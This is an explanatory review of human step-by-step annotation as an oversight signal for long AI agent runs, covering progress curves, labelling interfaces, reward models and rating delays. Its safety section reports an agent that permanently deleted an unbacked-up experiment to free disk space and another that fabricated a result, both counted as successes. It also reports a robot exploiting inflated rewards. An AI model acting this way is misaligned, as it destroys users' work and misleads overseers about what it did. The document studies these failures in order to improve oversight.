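# Moment-by-moment human annotation as an oversight signal for long agent trajectories

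## What moment-by-moment annotation is and why it is proposed

Moment-by-moment human annotation is a way of supervising AI systems in which people judge a long piece of work at many points instead of once at the end. Developers can use the judgments to stop a run that is going wrong, compare systems, or train the next version. Emotion researchers have long collected continuous ratings from people, but using such ratings on AI agents is newer and much less settled.

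An agent is an AI model that can use tools to act as well as answer. It reads files, runs commands, clicks through web pages or moves a robot arm, and uses the result to choose its next action. A trajectory is the full record, in order, of what the agent saw and did in one run. It is made up of steps, each small enough for a person to judge on its own. A step may be one frame of video for a robot, and is usually one tool call and its result for a software agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is what the environment returned. The number of steps in a task is its horizon.

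Agent runs are now long enough to be awkward to supervise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 programming tasks in large, unfamiliar codebases. The typical request was 148 words long, and the median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. Run length had little relation to score. Step counts are a rough measure, though, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

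### One label or many

Most evaluations judge a run once, by whether it passes its tests. That verdict on the whole trajectory is its outcome label, which Rahman and colleagues call "a single bit". A step label is a human judgment of one step, so an annotator who works through a whole run produces a sequence of step labels.

The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts tasks many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come directly from an outcome label. When it depends on human judgment, training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human judgments and use it to score the other attempts. A process reward model scores individual steps, and human step labels are one source of its training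 data.

Suppose a coding agent has 40 steps to fix a failing test for a function that reads dates. At step 12 it changes a helper function that other parts of the program also use, which breaks those parts without producing an error message. The agent keeps working on the date function until step 31, when it runs the full set of tests and discovers the damage. It repairs the helper at step 36, and at step 40 all the tests pass, including the original one.

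The outcome label is "success", the same label a clean run would get. A progress curve, which records how complete an annotator judges the task to be at each moment, contains more information. The table shows two plausible curves, one from an annotator who watches the run as it happens and one from an annotator who has already seen the whole recording.

| Step | What the agent has just done | Judged live | Judged from the recording |
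|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the task | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | Found the faulty date function | 25% | 25% |
| 12 | Changed the shared helper (the harmful edit) | 35% | 15% |
| 30 | Rewritten the date function | 80% | 50% |
| 31 | Run all the tests and seen the damage | 45% | 50% |
| 35 | Traced the damage to the helper | 50% | 55% |
| 36 | Repaired the helper | 85% | 85% |
| 40 | Passed every test | 100% | 100% |

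Neither annotator was careless. The live annotator had no evidence of harm at step 12, and none appeared for another 19 steps. This gap between an error and the first sign of it is called the recognition delay, and annotators cannot shorten it by paying closer attention.

### Three ways of recording a judgment

A live rating is a judgment a person gives while the agent acts, typically with a key press or a slider, without pausing or rewinding. Rating live takes no longer than the run itself and makes it possible to intervene. However, each rating arrives slightly late because people need time to see, decide and respond.

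An annotator working from a recording can pause and replay it before drawing the progress curve. Roboticists have a version of this called reward sketching. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a method in which users draw coarse reward curves instead of labeling every timestep.

The third form suits agents whose work consists of text and tool calls. The annotator reads the log and gives each step a label from a short list. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs this way. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but changes little, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. For example, a step gets 0 if the agent requests a valid web address but the page turns out to be missing. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it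 also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to a part of the task that the error does not affect.

Rules like that one affect the labels a good deal. In the invented run, it could put −1 on as many as 24 steps, from the edit at step 12 to the step before the repair. Rahman and colleagues judge each step on its own. They define an error as a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence available to the agent at the time, and takes the task off any path that could still solve it. By that standard, step 12 might be the only error in the run. Even step 12 might not count if nothing the agent had seen by then suggested that other code relied on the helper. A reward model trained on the first set of labels would learn something quite different from one trained on the second, although both sets cover the same 40 steps.

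### Four things a rating can mean

An annotator who gives a step seven out of ten could be answering at least four different questions, and a lot of confusion about step ratings comes from failing to distinguish them.

It could be an estimate of how complete the task is, which is what a progress curve records. Such an estimate is a judgment about the state of the work, regardless of who or what brought it there.

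The rating could instead measure whether a particular step moved the task forward. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a score for a state from a "progress delta" for the change between states. In principle, the delta can be calculated from the scores. If *p*(*t*) is the judged completion after step *t*, the advance made by that step is *p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1). In the invented run, this subtraction gives misleading results. The live curve falls most at step 31, by 35 points, but at that step the agent sensibly ran all the tests, which revealed the damage from an earlier edit. The subtraction penalizes the step that found the damage and gives the harmful edit ten points of credit.

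Whether a step was correct is a separate question from whether it made progress. A correct step can leave the task where it was, like the request for the missing web page. A step that is incorrect but may still make progress is harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate desktop computers, describes a step that adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug. A judge could reasonably mark that step as progress or as no progress. The study's annotators therefore answer separate questions about each step: which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether it completed it. Fan and colleagues' +1 label combines correctness and progress, which makes labelling quicker, but a lower label doesn't show which of the two the step lacked.

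Finally, the rating could compare the step with what this agent would usually have done. Reinforcement learning has a precise term for this, the advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the expected result from situation *s* if the agent behaves as usual, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected result if it first takes action *a* and then behaves as usual. Suppose the agent would succeed in 80 of 100 attempts continued from just before step 12, but in only 60 of 100 continued from just after the harmful edit. The edit then has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The repair at step 36 might have an advantage of only 0.02, even though both curves in the table rise steeply there. If this agent nearly always repairs damage once it has traced the cause, its chance of success might already be 90 in 100 before the repair and rise only to 92 in 100 after it.

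Many training methods use advantage, but it is probably the hardest of the four quantities for a person to supply. An annotator can see how much of a task is done, but to judge advantage they must also know how the agent usually behaves, which changes during training. A step that was unusually good for the agent a month ago may be routine now.

### Why anyone wants ratings this dense

The oldest argument for moment-by-moment annotation concerns credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve praise or blame for a result. If the only reward is for success at step 40, the simplest training methods reinforce all 40 steps equally, so a harmful edit is reinforced as much as the step that repaired it. Failed runs pose a similar problem. Wang and colleagues note in *OSWorld-Pro* that an agent that completes eight subgoals and fails the ninth gets the same zero reward as one that fails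 the first.

A single pass-or-fail score can leave out a lot of information about an agent's work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, ran 15 models for up to three hours per task and scored the work every 30 minutes. On 30 tasks in which the agent had to reproduce the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering program, the average score was 0.221 out of 1 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with credit for partial progress. Regular scoring can also show when an agent overwrites work it had already done correctly. These scores came from automatic checks, so they are evidence that intermediate information exists, but they don't settle whether human annotators are the right people to collect it. Partial progress may also be of little use to someone who needs a complete program.

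Moment-by-moment annotation could also catch errors early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the step where the fault entered. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. On a 40-step task, that would put the fault near step 7 and leave about 27 steps in which somebody could have intervened. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model, Claude, produced the labels, so the figures suggest an opportunity to intervene but don't prove that a human observer would take it. Rahman and colleagues used human labels of the first mistake and found that agents recovered from it in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed it in 38.5%.

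The argument most relevant to safety is that a good result can hide a bad method. One agent that Rahman and colleagues studied ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held an experiment that nobody had backed up, and several weeks of computing work were permanently lost. The build then succeeded, and the run counted as solved. Another agent made up a result it should have computed, and also passed. An outcome check could in principle look for deleted files or invented numbers, but somebody would have to think of each harm beforehand. A person reading the steps might notice a harm that nobody had anticipated.

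### What could go wrong with the ratings

Moment-by-moment annotation helps only if the ratings are good and affordable. Zhang and colleagues call dense manual annotation costly, subjective and hard to scale, especially on long tasks that allow several valid strategies. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from ICML, a major machine-learning conference, describes the transcripts of long runs as too large for consistent expert review. The *OSWorld-Pro* labels alone took more than 5,000 person-hours.

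Rahman and colleagues go further and say that people cannot locate failures at scale in runs of hundreds of steps. Yet their own work depends on human labels, because the AI models they tested usually failed at the task too. When asked to find the first mistake in a run, the best of six leading models succeeded in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The realistic proposal is therefore usually that people label enough steps, well enough, for a model to learn to label the rest, rather than watch everything themselves.

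Bias is a separate problem from carelessness because it can push every annotator the same way. An annotator who knows that the 40-step run passed may excuse the edit at step 12, while one who has just watched the tests fail may judge it more harshly than the evidence at step 12 justified. Annotators who share a bias can therefore agree and still be wrong.

Agreement is nonetheless the usual first test of whether labels mean anything, and it needs a correction for luck. Imagine two annotators who ignore the log and mark steps at random, each calling 90% of them correct. They will still agree on 82% of steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes the share of agreement that chance would produce:

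kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Fan and colleagues report raw agreement of 89.1% and a kappa of 0.767. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of steps, and that the annotators achieved roughly 36 of the remaining 47 percentage points. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and can treat labels of 40% and 90% complete as a larger disagreement than labels of 40% and 45%.

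## How annotators record progress, and which scales work

A progress curve assigns a percentage to every moment of a run. Most of the evidence about how to choose those percentages comes from robotics, where annotators can see the state of the task on video. Since 2019, several robotics teams have moved from asking annotators for numbers towards asking for simpler judgments and calculating the numbers from those.

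### Reward sketching

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a way of drawing progress curves by hand in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). They wanted a robot arm to learn tasks such as lifting a green block or stacking it on a red one. Nobody had written a reward formula for those tasks, so the rewards had to come from human judgment.

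A person operates the robot arm remotely to record some demonstrations. An annotator then opens a recording and moves a cursor back and forth along its timeline while the screen shows the matching frame. A recording usually lasts 20 seconds and contains 200 frames. As the cursor moves, the annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task has advanced. A green zone at the top of the scale is only for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. A reward model learns from these curves and scores all the recordings that nobody has annotated.

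Because annotators draw through the video without stopping at each frame, one person can label hundreds of frames per minute. The team collected 585 sketched episodes for lifting a cloth, 894 for lifting the green block and 1,201 for stacking. Annotators sketched demonstrations first and later mostly the trained robot's own attempts, partly to correct falsely high rewards that the robot had learned to exploit.

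The trained arm lifted familiar blocks in 80% of trials and stacked them in 60%. It lifted unfamiliar objects in 50% of trials and stacked them in 40%. Each of these figures comes from only ten starting positions. The arm also lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 trials.

In a second experiment, the robot learned to insert a USB key into a computer while an annotator kept refining the reward model. The annotator sketched 100 demonstrations beforehand and 65 ± 10 more episodes during training. At 15 seconds per episode, the sketches covered about 40 minutes of video. The success rate, averaged over three runs, passed 80% within eight hours.

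These results show that sketches were good enough to train on, but not that they were better than other labels, because the team didn't test any others. A large part of the benefit came from the unsketched recordings. The lifting robot failed every trial when the team trained it only on recordings of lifting.

### Annotators agreed on order but not on scale

Cabi and colleagues observed that annotators largely agreed on which moments within an episode were better than others, but often disagreed about the numbers, so one person's 0.3 could be another's 0.45. They reported no agreement statistic. Because a reward model trained to reproduce the sketched values would have received conflicting targets for similar frames, they trained it mainly to put frames from the same episode in the right order.

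The training penalty has two parts. Write *s* for the height of the sketch and *r* for the model's score. The ranking loss applies to two frames *q* and *t* from one episode when the sketch puts *q* more than 0.2 above *t*:

ranking loss = max(0, *r*(*t*) − *r*(*q*) + 0.1)

The success loss applies to single frames, and depends on whether the sketch is above 0.85:

- If *s*(*x*) > 0.85, success loss = max(0, 0.9 − *r*(*x*))
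- If *s*(*x*) < 0.85, success loss = max(0, *r*(*x*) − 0.7)

The total is the ranking loss plus ten times the success loss.

Suppose an annotator sketches 0.60 for a frame in which the gripper holds the green block, and 0.30 for an earlier frame in which the gripper is still reaching for it. The model scores these frames 0.50 and 0.45. The sketched gap of 0.30 is large enough for the ranking loss to apply. The model has the order right, but its gap of 0.05 is smaller than the required margin of 0.1, so the loss is 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.05. Both frames are unsuccessful and score below 0.7, so the success loss is zero. Training would widen the model's gap to 0.10, where the ranking loss for this pair is also zero.

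A second annotator who sketched the same frames at 0.70 and 0.45 would produce the same loss, despite using a different scale. But if an annotator drew a flatter curve, with values of 0.40 and 0.30, the gap would fall below the 0.2 threshold and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

Success is the only point where the scale is fixed for every annotator. If an annotator sketches 0.95 for a frame with the green block resting on the red one, and the model scores it 0.80, the success loss is 0.10. Multiplying by ten gives 1.0, which is twenty times the ranking loss in the example. The reward model therefore learns a fairly firm line between finished and unfinished, and below that line it learns mostly an ordering.

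### From curves to marks

Later projects used sketches more sparingly or dropped them. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) treated sketching as one of several possible sources of step labels. In one version, the reward model learned from labelled demonstrations and from unlabelled recordings in which every step received a reward of zero.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) used clicks instead of a curve in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The agents moved through a simulated house, following spoken-style instructions such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub. Raters browsed five-minute recordings and clicked wherever the agent moved towards its goal or away from it. They made about 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds, and 5.1 million marks in all.

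The team had considered asking which of two episodes was better. But the episodes had different rooms, conversations and tasks, which made them hard to compare, so the team compared moments within one episode. A positive mark between two moments means that the rater prefers the later one, and a negative mark means the opposite. The reward model gives each moment a utility *U*, and training fits the utilities to these preferences:

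probability of preferring the later moment = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*U*(later) − *U*(earlier)))

For example, if the later moment's utility is higher by 2, the predicted probability is about 88%. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, so raters don't have to supply numbers. But the marks don't record how large a gain or loss was. When a positive and a negative mark both fell between two moments, the team couldn't tell whether the gain outweighed the loss, so they left that pair out of training.

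Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use even simpler labels in *ARM*. Annotators classify the change between two points in a robot video as progressing, stagnant or regressing. These categories resemble the +1, 0 and −1 labels that Fan and colleagues used for text-based agents, but ARM's labels describe only a change in the task, not whether the action was correct.

In a study with five annotators, each person labelled 250 samples per eight-hour shift with the three categories, compared with 100 when marking where each subtask began and ended. Mao and colleagues criticize 0-to-1 scores as subjective and tiring, but they didn't time anyone giving them. A towel-folding robot trained with a reward model built on the three-category labels succeeded in 92.3% of trials, compared with 78.5% for an earlier method based on subtasks. The reward model's design also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed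 to the labels alone. A further change to the training method raised the success rate to 99.4%.

### Four interfaces compared

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which NVIDIA published in November, compares the options more directly. Twelve annotators labeled 100 robot trajectories with four interfaces, and two reviewers then jointly checked each annotation. Annotators mark only two kinds of stretch, and anything unmarked counts as normal. A stretch is "suboptimal" when the robot performs badly without physically failing, such as by holding a screw at the wrong angle, and "regressed" when the robot loses ground, such as by dropping the screw.

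| Interface | What the annotator supplies | Accepted | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct points | Numerical progress scores | 0.76 | 2.6 ± 0.6 |
| Action quality only | Suboptimal and regressed stretches | 0.90 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| Subtask boundaries only | The moments when subtasks end | 0.96 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Boundaries and action quality | Both of the above | 0.90 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |

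Scoring progress directly as a number took the longest, about 70% longer than using the combined interface. Reviewers also sent back nearly a quarter of these numerical annotations, the highest rate of any method. Marking only subtask boundaries was quickest, and those annotations were accepted most often, but they don't record failures in the middle of a subtask.

Acceptance here is the share of annotations that followed the interface's written protocol without needing revision. An annotation can follow the protocol and still misrepresent the task if the protocol divides the task badly. Each interface also has its own protocol, and annotators have fewer ways to break a protocol that requires less of them. The 0.96 acceptance rate for subtask boundaries is therefore not evidence that they are more accurate than the richer labels.

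The study also seems to conflict with ARM, in which marking subtasks was slower than assigning three-way labels. If an ARM sample is a whole towel-folding episode, which averaged about 74 seconds, its annotators spent roughly 1.6 minutes per minute of video on three-way labels and 3.9 on subtask boundaries. The time for three-way labels is close to Grana's 1.4 for action quality, but the time for subtask boundaries is more than three times Grana's 1.1. ARM's annotators may have had to place each boundary more precisely, or the boundaries may have been less clear, since it is harder to tell when a towel becomes flat than when a toy wing is in place.

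To test whether the combined labels improve training, Cao and colleagues then trained RoboMeter, an existing robot reward model, once on its original progress targets and once on targets built from their labels. One test paired a well-executed moment with a badly executed moment of the same subtask in another episode. With the new targets, the model scored the better moment higher in 83.8% of pairs for assembling a toy airplane and 87.0% for a toy car, up from 63.9% and 76.0% with the original targets (chance is 50%).

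Another test measured how often the model's score fell after a failure and rose again on recovery. The new targets raised this rate from 59.7% to 70.2% for the airplane and from 49.3% to 84.9% for the car. Random scores would pass about 60% of the time, given one score per second and a three-second window for the fall, so the airplane result is only modestly better than chance. The human marks used in both tests also reflect much the same ideas of quality and failure as the training labels, which probably favours a model trained on those labels.

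### The dropped screw

Grana's annotators never supply a percentage, so a formula has to produce it. If the task has *K* subtasks, the robot has completed *k* of them, and *p* is its progress on the current one from 0 to 1, then:

whole-task progress = (*k* + *p*) ÷ *K*

In the airplane task, the robot has finished six of nine subtasks, including placing a wing, and is inserting a screw. It works normally for 8.3 seconds and then drops the screw. It regains no progress for the next 19 seconds. It picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw. It grasps the screw again and inserts it 37.2 seconds after the subtask began.

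Just before the drop, the formula gives *p* = 0.88, so whole-task progress is 6.88/9, or 76%. The drop resets *p* to zero, and progress returns to 6/9, or 67%, which still includes credit for the wing because it is still in place. Progress stays at 67% during the part with the drill, then rises to 7/9, or 78%, when the screw goes in.

The value of 0.88 comes from two settings. The researchers studied more than 20 earlier trials, some with deliberate failures, and found that the latest failures happened just short of 95% of the way through insertion. The fastest robot took about 9 seconds to get that far. They therefore assign an interrupted attempt a progress value of 0.95 × (its length ÷ 9 seconds), capped at 0.95, which here gives 0.95 × 8.33/9 = 0.88. A third setting makes progress increase 20 times faster during normal execution than during suboptimal execution. In a successful ten-second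 attempt that was half normal and half suboptimal, the normal half would account for about 95% of the progress.

Simpler labels describe the same event less well. A curve based only on subtask boundaries shows no dip, while one based only on action quality falls to zero, as if the whole airplane had been taken apart. The researchers also reconstructed the curve using ARM's method, which adds up positive and negative changes. That curve sank slowly after the drop and stayed near its earlier level, but a longer struggle could have pushed it below 6/9, removing credit for work that was still intact.

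The formula makes curves more consistent, but it moves the arbitrary choices from the annotator to whoever writes the list of subtasks. Every subtask is worth one ninth, whether it is easy or hard, and splitting one of them in two would change every percentage. The formula also assumes that finished work stays finished. If the robot knocked the wing off while reaching for the screw, the formula would still count the wing as attached.

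The method also requires a recording, because the value at each moment depends on how the attempt later ended, which someone rating live couldn't know. If a subtask ends in failure, its final attempt gets zero progress throughout, even if it began well.

### Signed keyframes and milestone rubrics

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still collect numerical progress scores, but fewer of them. An annotator reads the instruction and writes a plan that divides the task into milestones, usually from 0% to 100%. The annotator then marks only the moments when something changes, such as a completed subgoal, a failed grasp or the start of a recovery, and gives each a value. Zero is the robot's starting state, and negative values mean a worse state than that. A robot that knocks a cup onto the floor before achieving anything could score −20%, which a scale from 0 to 1 can't express.

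Each mark comes with a written description of the scene and the action, an explanation of the score, and a plan for correcting any mistake. The full collection has about 464,000 marks on 35,230 video records, or roughly 13 per record. Annotators still choose the scores themselves, so the scale problem that Cabi and colleagues found could recur. The written plan should limit this problem by giving the annotator fixed reference points, although two annotators could write different plans for the same task.

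*ACAP* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used progress scores to compare ways of organising AI agents that write code to control a robot, and to see which got further sooner. Annotators followed a rubric for each task and marked the first frame in which the robot reached each milestone. In a task to put four flowers in a vase, each flower placed was worth 25%. Annotators could also give partial scores, and the interface hid which system they were watching.

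The resulting curve keeps the highest score reached so far, so it never falls. This works well for comparing speed. After five minutes, neither of the two main systems had completed any task, but their average progress was 28.9 and 18.0 out of 100. It works poorly for supervision, because a flower placed in the vase would still count if it fell out a minute later.

The table applies each scheme's rules to the dropped screw. The milestone row assumes a rubric with nine equal milestones.

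| Scheme | Screw nearly in | Screw dropped | Screw inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sketch (Cabi and colleagues) | A height the annotator chooses | Lower | Higher |
| Progress and regress marks (Interactive Agents Team) | Positive mark at the grasp | Negative mark | Positive mark |
| Three-way labels (Mao and colleagues) | Progressing | Regressing, then possibly stagnant | Progressing |
| Boundaries and action quality (Cao and colleagues) | 76% | 67% | 78% |
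| Signed keyframes (Zhai and colleagues) | A value based on the plan | Lower, but above zero | Higher |
| Milestone rubric (He and colleagues) | 67%, or more with partial credit | No change | 78% |

### Choosing between scores, rankings and milestones

Rankings require the least effort from annotators and rely on the kind of judgment that Cabi and colleagues found annotators make most consistently. They are a sensible choice when the only aim is to train a reward model. However, a ranking within one run can't show which of two runs got further, or whether dropping a screw is worse than holding it crookedly. Reward sketching needed the green success zone partly for this reason.

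Milestones give different runs a common scale, which makes them better for comparing systems or reporting how far an agent got. They are coarse, because progress between milestones isn't recorded unless another kind of label covers it. Absolute scores could in principle provide both a common scale and fine detail, but they were the slowest and least often accepted labels in Grana's study, and annotators in DeepMind's study disagreed about the scale.

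In the best-supported design at present, therefore, people mark when parts of the task are finished and where the work went wrong, and a fixed rule turns those marks into numbers. The support is thin because it comes mainly from one company's study of robot manipulation, which measured whether annotators followed instructions but not whether their labels were correct.

### Why elapsed time is a poor substitute

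Labelling progress automatically would be much cheaper than using annotators. The most common automatic method, according to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, takes a successful demonstration and treats later frames as closer to completion. This works only if progress is steady throughout the demonstration.

In the airplane example, elapsed time doesn't match progress. The robot starts to recover the screw 27.3 seconds into the 37.2-second subtask. A label based on time would put insertion at 73% complete at that moment, although the robot isn't holding the screw. Counting steps in a software run has the same problem, since repeated failures add steps without adding progress.

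Progress is also uneven when the work succeeds. Zhang and colleagues point out that reaching a major subgoal can advance a task suddenly, while careful alignment may look like a long plateau. A model also has to distinguish slow, useful work from work that makes no progress. Repetition makes this harder because a robot looks much the same picking up its second object as its first, although the task is further along.

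Zhai and colleagues took two steps to keep reward models from simply learning to score later frames higher. They made artificial clips that run backwards and then forwards again, with the target progress falling and rising to match. They also recorded real failures, because reversed video doesn't show what a slipping grasp or a collision looks like. Progress falls at least once in 41% of their records, but they caused many of these failures on purpose, so this percentage is a poor guide to how often robots normally lose progress.

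### Tasks that resist a curve

Some tasks have no natural percentage of progress. Cabi and colleagues give the example of walking, where the movements repeat, so a frame from the tenth stride looks like one from the first. They also expect trouble with tasks where speed of movement matters, since an annotator can't easily judge speed by comparing two still frames. Sketching works best when people can reliably tell which of two moments is further along.

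Exploration is also difficult because annotators can disagree about whether learning counts as progress. A coding agent might spend 15 steps reading files and ruling out possible causes of a bug. The program is no closer to working, but the agent knows more about where to look. One annotator could reasonably draw a flat line and another a steady climb. Three-way labels don't avoid the problem, because the annotator still has to decide whether a useful dead end counts as progressing or stagnant.

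Any scheme that fixes the order of subtasks in advance works poorly for tasks with several valid routes. Grana's formula follows a list of subtasks and gives no credit for a later one until the earlier ones are finished. A developer can supply a different list, but only one order applies at a time. The rubric for the flowers is more flexible because each flower earns 25%, whichever goes in first.

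That works because every route to a full vase passes through the same four results. But two programmers fixing the same bug may share no result except the final passing test, if one repairs the faulty function and the other replaces it with a library. Under a rubric written around the first solution, the second programmer would be scored as making no progress until almost the end. For work like this, it may be more practical to ask whether each step was sensible given what the agent knew than how much of the task is done.

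## The delay between an event and its rating

A live rating is useful only if it is matched to the right step, and two kinds of delay can prevent this. The reaction delay is the time an annotator takes to respond to what they see. The recognition delay is the time before an error produces anything the annotator could see.

Suppose each step of the 40-step coding run takes ten seconds, and an annotator rates the run live with one key for "good" and another for "bad". The agent finishes the harmful edit, step 12, after 120 seconds. The first sign of damage is the test output at the end of step 31, after 310 seconds. The annotator reads it and presses "bad" at 313 seconds, during step 32. The reaction delay is 3 seconds and the recognition delay is 190 seconds.

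Researchers have studied reaction delay for years and can correct much of it. Most of their methods do nothing about recognition delay.

### TAMER: guessing which action a rating was for

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for training agents from live ratings. A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent receives no other reward.

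The software learns a model of the trainer, *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), which predicts the trainer's rating for taking action *a* in situation *s*. At each step, it collects any ratings the trainer has keyed in since the previous step and adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to them. The agent then takes the available action with the highest predicted rating. If the trainer pressed nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

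In practice, an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted rating still tries new actions. When a trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted rating falls below that of some alternative, and the agent switches.

Most reinforcement learning agents try to maximise the total reward they expect over time. A TAMER agent maximises only the rating it expects for its next action, which a University of Texas at Austin summary describes as using a discount factor of 0. If the model predicts a rating of 0.8 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right, the agent turns left, even if turning right would lead to higher ratings later. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects, so each rating is a complete judgement of recent behaviour.

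That leaves the problem of deciding which behaviour the trainer meant. It hardly arises in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second and trainers could rate each placement separately. It does arise when an agent acts several times a second. For those tasks TAMER has a credit assigner, which starts from a delay density *f*, a curve showing how likely each reaction delay is. A step's credit is the probability that the key press was a response to it:

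credit = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = the time since the step ended to *x* = the time since it began

Knox and Stone modeled the delay between an event and its rating in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. They assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely and no others occurred. The probability density is therefore 1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 2.5 within that range and zero outside it.

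If a robot acts ten times a second and a trainer presses "good" just as an action ends, the two most recent actions get no credit, because nobody could have responded to them so quickly. The four actions before those, which ran from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before the press, get 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 each. Older actions get no credit.

The software multiplies its predicted ratings for those four actions by their credits and adds the results. If the predictions are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, the combined prediction is 0.2. A press worth +1 leaves an error of 0.8, and training adjusts the model using all four actions in proportion to their credit. If the trainer was responding to only one of them, the other three receive some undeserved praise. Over many presses this should partly average out, as long as the same actions don't always occur together.

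Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents with TAMER. Over 20 attempts, their agents did better in total than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although one version had roughly caught up after five attempts. The experiment didn't test TAMER without the credit assigner, so it doesn't show how much the delay correction contributed.

TAMER is particularly vulnerable to recognition delay because it doesn't look ahead. If a trainer approved the harmful edit at step 12 and disapproved at step 31, the disapproval would affect only the actions just before the key press. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent could assign some of the later penalty to the edit. Knox and Stone recognised the difficulty and left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work.

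### Deep TAMER: a new loss and repeated use of each rating

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network that could work from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

They also changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Write *h* for the trainer's rating and *c* for a step's credit:

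- TAMER: loss = ½ × (*h* − the sum of *c* × *Ĥ* over all the steps in the window)²
- Deep TAMER: loss for each step = *c* × (*Ĥ* − *h*)²

In the robot example, suppose the model predicts 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the four actions and the trainer presses +1. The weighted predictions add up to 1, so TAMER's loss is zero and the model learns nothing, although every prediction is wrong by 1. Deep TAMER's four losses add up to 1, and training moves each prediction towards the rating. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, since trainers judge individual actions. But if the trainer meant to rate only one action in the window, Deep TAMER also moves the predictions for the others towards that rating.

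TAMER learned from each rating once, whereas Deep TAMER stores every rating in a feedback replay buffer, together with all the steps that could have prompted it. It trains on each new rating immediately and on a sample of stored ratings every 10 frames. Trainers pressed a key only about once every 25 frames, so most of the learning came from reusing old ratings. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 ratings.

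Nine people trained Bowling agents this way. After seven minutes, the agents' average score had passed the trainers' average, and six of the nine trainers eventually produced an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the images in the same 15 minutes, probably because its linear model was too simple.

The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their ratings came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. This was a small-scale recognition delay, because the result of a throw isn't visible until the ball arrives. Deep TAMER worked despite this delay because its delay density was flat from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which puts about 53% of the credit on the period two to four seconds before the key press. A curve suggested in the original TAMER paper puts only about 1% there and produced worse agents in a comparison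 with eight or nine trainers per curve.

At 20 frames per second, the wider window spreads the credit for each rating across about 76 frames, but only a few of them contain a decision that affected the score. The approach also depends on the ball taking a similar time to reach the pins on every throw.

Choosing the delay density is still largely guesswork. Poole and Lee (2021) reviewed the field in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* and found that the best choice was mostly unexplored. GUIDE, a later system that learns from live ratings, assumes a constant delay.

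### How long people take to judge something

Emotion researchers have measured the delay more directly. In a typical study, people watch a recording of a conversation and move a cursor continuously to show how the speaker seems to feel. Two common scales are activation (also called arousal), from calm to active, and valence, from negative to positive.

Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, picked five moments when a speaker showed a clear emotion and measured how long each of six annotators took to move the cursor in response. The average delay was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 seconds for valence, and most delays were between one and six seconds. People can press a key within about 0.3 seconds of seeing a light come on, so the annotators probably spent most of the delay understanding and judging what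 they had seen.

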